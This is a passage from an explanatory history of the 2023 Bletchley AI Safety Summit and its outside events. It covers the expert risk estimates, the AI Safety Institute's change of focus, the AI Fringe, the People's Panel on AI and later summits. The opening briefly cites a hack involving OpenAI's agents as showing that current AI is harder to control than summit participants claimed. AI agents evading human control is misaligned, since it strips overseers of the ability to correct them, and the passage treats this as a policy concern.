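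Participants in the Bletchley session on loss of control had described current systems as relatively easy to control, because they needed human prompting, generally failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. Less than three years later, that description did not fit OpenAI's agents. The incident also combined the summit's two main subjects, cyber-attack and loss of control.

The signatories had called existential risks "remote", and the hack did not threaten anyone's existence. They may still be right about extinction. But most of the risks discussed at the summit were less extreme, and some were not remote.

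Expert opinion has also moved away from the letter's sharp contrast. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts gave one set of estimates for a world with no additional measures against AI risks and another for a world with practical, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks they rated most severe:

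| Risk | No additional measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

These figures are weak evidence about extinction because they average personal judgements and a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe. But the figure for corporate power, which the letter complained about, is in the same range as the figures for the weapons that worried Sunak. The figures for inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10% with practical measures in place.

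The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted also considered AI users and affected people the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose models and governments the most responsible. Both sides of the 2023 dispute could cite these findings, since the government had mostly invited those with the power to act and the signatories wanted a place for the people who would be harmed if the invitees failed to act.

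### Whether the two agendas compete

Worrying about one kind of AI risk does not seem to make ordinary people worry less about the other. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about an AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of one, but they remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. This does not settle the matter for governments, which have to leave some topics out of a two-day summit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

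Martin, who supported the summit, worried that hype about extinction could divert effort, as had happened in cybersecurity. A decade or two earlier, he wrote, governments prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and paid less attention to the software flaws that allowed data theft on an industrial scale.

The AI Safety Institute later ruled out a focus on bias, but extinction was not the stated reason. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine everything from bias to the most extreme risks. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle (2025), writing to a parliamentary committee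 as technology secretary, listed weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as reasons for the change. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start; if so, Sunak's promise about bias never had much influence on its work.

The two camps have also become harder to tell apart. The AI Now Institute (2025), which signed the letter, has warned that security weaknesses in frontier models could threaten national security. The TUC wrote in August 2025 that today's AI systems are "the least capable they will ever be". Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in January 2026 in which one peer asked, in the same point, for binding law ahead of superintelligence and a definition of safety that included financial and mental health risks.

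Checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen still takes quite different expertise from checking a benefits system for bias, and Martin doubted that "AI safety" was a single thing. The legal powers needed for these checks overlap far more. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's internal study of its benefits model only through a freedom of information request. Wijk and colleagues could examine OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave them access, and the company kept the right to redact what they wrote. A regulator with a legal right to inspect AI systems could have investigated both the benefits model and the agents.

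## The AI Fringe, other outside events and later summits

People who were not invited to Bletchley Park could take part in several other events that week. The largest was the AI Fringe, a series of public talks and panels that opened on 30 October 2023, the day of the letter, and ended on 3 November, the day after the summit. Two smaller events, the AI and Society Forum and the People's Summit for AI Safety, drew more of the government's critics.

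### Five days at the British Library

The Fringe's main venue was the British Library, with other events elsewhere in London and around the UK. The first two days were about widening the conversation, starting with "AI for everyone" and then what safety means in practice. The third day covered biology, culture and climate, the fourth covered work, law and democracy, and the fifth covered what should happen next. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) described the series as completely independent of the summit and linked to recordings of the talks, which were online by the following Monday.

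The communications firm Milltown Partners organised the AI Fringe, according to *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023). Gina Neff, who ran a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, was one of the speakers. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, which the organisers published in February 2024, lists 24 partners, none of them a union. About half were companies or business associations, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and the software company Workday. Most of the others were academic bodies, such as the British Academy, or civil society organisations, such as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

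Many of these partners were not outsiders. Four of the six organisations that had worked with the government on its consultation before the summit were also partners of the Fringe: the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the British Standards Institution. The organisers called the Fringe a complement to the summit and aimed to extend the discussion beyond frontier AI, rather than to protest. Someone who distrusted corporate influence at Bletchley could have made a milder version of the same complaint about the Fringe events at the British Library.

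Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the letter, was also on the report's five-member editorial team, alongside Milltown Partners and the AI company Faculty. The two roles are compatible, since the signatories wanted a wider range of people included in the discussions and the Fringe brought campaigners and companies together, although the governments were negotiating elsewhere.

The report has separate chapters for academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel. The first three each combine many contributions, and the editors warned readers not to attribute the views to any one organisation. In the civil society chapter, contributors wrote that the public and civil society were absent from decisions on AI policy. They wanted a law letting regulators obtain information about AI systems and enforce their decisions, because they did not think voluntary codes made companies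 put safety first. They also asked the government to consult workers and their representatives about AI in the workplace.

The industry chapter overlaps with the letter in some respects. Its contributors wanted regulators to take the lead and give companies clear rules. They also urged the government to prioritize public concerns about the present effects of AI while still preparing for existential risks. Their reasons were partly commercial. They warned that excluding underrepresented groups from the discussion could slow those groups' adoption of AI as well as increase inequality.

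The editors were encouraged that the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation included some of the concerns raised at the Fringe, such as bias, privacy and skills. This is weak evidence that the Fringe influenced the government, since many people had raised the same concerns before the Fringe began.

### Unions and the sessions on work

The Fringe did more than the summit to include unions, but apparently not in its main session on work. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) lists the speakers for that session, held at the British Library on 2 November. They came from organisations including Lloyds Banking Group, Faculty, the Raspberry Pi computer education charity, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers. The list includes no union speaker, and Neff, who was on the panel,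 did not mention one in her account.

Unions did take part the day before, at Making the Future Work, a conference at the Shard. The Institute for the Future of Work held it with Warwick Business School. Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *IFOW x AI Fringe Summit* (2023) describes it as part of the Fringe's stream on the future of work. A photograph published by Warwick Business School shows Naomi Pohl, general secretary of the Musicians' Union, on a panel with an actor, a barrister and a culture official from the Greater London Authority. The Communication Workers Union's account of pressure on postal workers came from the same conference.

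A voice artist also gave the conference the sort of testimony the letter's signatories had wanted ministers to hear. The artist said AI models had destroyed much of their work, IFOW reported. Developers had trained the models on recordings from casting sessions without telling the artist, asking for consent or paying adequate compensation.

The conference was official only as part of the Fringe. Warwick Business School called it an "official fringe event" for the summit, which could give the impression that the government had organised it.

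Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work said in the school's account that the organisers had pushed risks to workers "right up the Summit agenda". Her institute's own article about Sunak's closing remarks on jobs was more cautious and suggested three possible influences on him: the Americans, who had given work a prominent place in a new executive order on AI; the civil society guests at Bletchley; and the Fringe. Sunak might also have talked about jobs without any of them.

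### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI, which was the closest thing that week to what the letter had asked for. Eleven members of the public followed the Fringe for four days, questioned experts, deliberated and made recommendations.

The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such panels by lottery, selected the members. Tennison and Davies explain in *Let’s give people power over AI* that the selection was random but designed to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups, regions, and levels of deprivation and familiarity with AI. Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) had announced twelve members, but eleven took part. They came from across England and had backgrounds that included engineering, caring, the civil service and running a tearoom.

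The organisers had only six weeks to set up the panel. They started with AI that members already knew from phones, smart speakers and job application websites. Members then tried AI tools and learned, for example, that ChatGPT could not answer questions about that day's weather. Tennison and Davies wrote that fear was the main emotion at the start, and that people became more hopeful as they understood the limits of the technology.

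The members went to Fringe sessions on subjects such as work and democracy. They also watched recordings from Bletchley of the first day's closing session, in which the working groups reported their conclusions. On 2 November they met four experts, one of them from the government's science and technology department, according to Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). They spent the last morning on their recommendations and presented them that afternoon. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published all seven, which in shortened form were:

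1. A global body to govern AI, bringing together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the Global South.
2. A British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making", informed by specialists.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities at school, at work and at home.
4. Training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps paid for by a tax fund with contributions from employers.
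5. A continuing national conversation about AI, in which the panel would keep a role.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency, for instance through a version of an aircraft's "black box" that would protect companies' intellectual property but be open to scrutiny when something went wrong.

The training fund and the black box are the most concrete ideas. The second recommendation goes somewhat further than the letter because citizens would work with the government on the decisions themselves.

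Reviewing the week's events, the members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration had recognised the importance of AI safety. They wanted to hear more about the current harms of AI, particularly through social media, and about the power of technologists. They also wanted practical safety systems to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

Davies (2023) summarised the fuller findings two weeks later in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*. The members did not want AI to replace judges or jurors, or to increase inequality or division in society. They also opposed profiling that undermined equality, one of the harms named in the letter.

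People from Google, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and techUK responded at the presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, praised the list and said that "we haven't heard enough from the people". The government does not appear to have published a reply, but the AI minister had answered a question about public participation before the summit. A member of the House of Lords recalled in City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* that the minister had pointed to two earlier consultations, each with just over 400 responses, and to the engagement before the summit. The peer wanted the government to be more ambitious and try citizens' assemblies.

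A panel of eleven cannot measure public opinion, because one person changing their mind would move any result by nine percentage points and a second lottery might have produced a rather different list. Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) reports that Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who advised the project, thinks large surveys are useful for some purposes but deliberation suits questions with difficult trade-offs.

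The signatories had also wanted the communities most exposed to harm to be heard, whereas random selection would include someone whom an algorithm had fired or profiled only by chance. The panel was not independent of the campaign for public participation either. Connected by Data convened the members and helped shape what they heard, so it is not very surprising that they recommended giving citizens a say. However, an independent evaluator did follow the process, with funding from the Ada Lovelace Institute.

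The panel is much better evidence that people with little knowledge of AI can say something useful about it after a few days. This was worth showing because the government had restricted the summit to people who had already worked on the subject. One member, Janet, recalled someone telling the panel that ordinary citizens could not understand the technology. She thought they could still ask what its value was and whether society wanted it. Henrietta Hopkins, whose firm ran the deliberation, had worried that six weeks was too little time to prepare, but afterwards she wanted to use the quick format in other work.

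Connected by Data acknowledged that such a panel would have limited power. It wrote that a review held alongside a summit might let the public influence policymakers without being "decision makers" themselves, which is less than an equal seat.

### The Forum and the People's Summit

The letter's coordinators appeared at a different event, the AI and Society Forum, held on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection, a museum and library near the British Library. Cantwell-Corn announced in the press release that all three organisations would speak there.

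Rachel Coldicutt's organisation, Promising Trouble, ran the Forum. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, published on 7 October, Coldicutt (2023) had called the summit a "closed-door, invitation-only event", more than three weeks before the letter used nearly the same words. She wrote that civil society groups had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent, but that by then they clearly would not succeed. She offered 154 free Forum tickets to campaigners, activists and "experts by experience", people with first-hand experience of a problem. Attendees were to shape most of the programme.

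About 150 people came to the Forum, roughly as many as attended Bletchley. Coldicutt (2023), in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*, counted 40 contributors and 18 sessions, on subjects including bias, labour organising and the use of AI at borders and in the justice system. The Forum was therefore closer in subject to the letter than most of the Fringe was. Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, joined a side conversation that afternoon.

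The People's Summit had taken place the day before, on 30 October. The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group that works on democracy and disinformation, led the coalition that organised it. The public could watch live online, and journalists could register to ask questions. The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit* lists eight speakers, none of whom appeared on behalf of a union. Most were researchers, campaigners or people from the film industry, including the actor and director Alex Winter, whom the organisers credited with a leading role in that year's Hollywood writers' strike.

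The Citizens were more openly hostile to the government than the Fringe's organisers. In *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety Summit* (2023), they called their event an "antidote" to Sunak's. They demanded competition that would break up monopolies, regulation that put privacy and safety first, strict oversight to prevent discrimination, and emergency measures by technology companies against election disinformation. The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) describes the online advertisements they aimed at people in and around Bletchley Park on 2 November. These used AI-generated images to accuse Sunak of letting technology platforms control him.

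Neither event seems to have been formally part of the Fringe. Coldicutt did not mention the Fringe in her announcement or her account of the day, and neither did The Citizens in their publicity. The Forum had a closer connection, because Promising Trouble contributed to the civil society chapter of the Fringe's report.

Some people were involved in both the official and unofficial events. Amba Kak was listed to speak at the People's Summit two days before she went to Bletchley. In the People's Summit press release, Marietje Schaake criticised governments for listening to companies that favoured self-regulation. She then chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, where she also passed on calls for randomly selected citizens to join bodies that advise on AI, and spoke at the Fringe the next day. Involvement in an outside event did not bar someone from the summit, but both women were established experts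 on technology policy.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The panel's organisers were already thinking about the next summits. On 3 November Davies asked whether the public could have a greater role in setting the agenda when South Korea and France took over as hosts. In February 2024, Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) proposed that organisers hold a public review alongside each summit, that sponsors pay for it, and that decision-makers use the results.

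The AI Fringe returned in some form for each of the next three summits, giving civil society somewhere to meet. The letter had asked for seats for unions and affected communities in the official sessions, and the Fringe's return is not evidence of how many they had.

The Fringe held a half-day event at the British Library after the Seoul summit in May 2024, too late to influence it. Speakers from Britain, South Korea and France discussed the summit's results, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024). Inclusivity had been a priority in Seoul, along with safety and innovation, but Neff still called for more citizens and civil society groups "at the table" when she spoke at the event.

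The French government came closer to addressing the letter's complaint about subject matter at the Paris summit in February 2025 by making the future of work one of the main themes. However, governments can discuss work without giving unions a say in the outcome. The Fringe ran a series of events alongside the summit, and the British Academy organised a panel on 11 February about how the social sciences, humanities and arts could help align AI with the public interest.

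The AI Fringe opened in 2023 with a day called "AI for everyone". For the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Fringe and techUK arranged an evening in London called *India AI Impact Summit debrief and drinks*. The invitation offered a chance to meet "fellow leaders shaping the future of AI policy".
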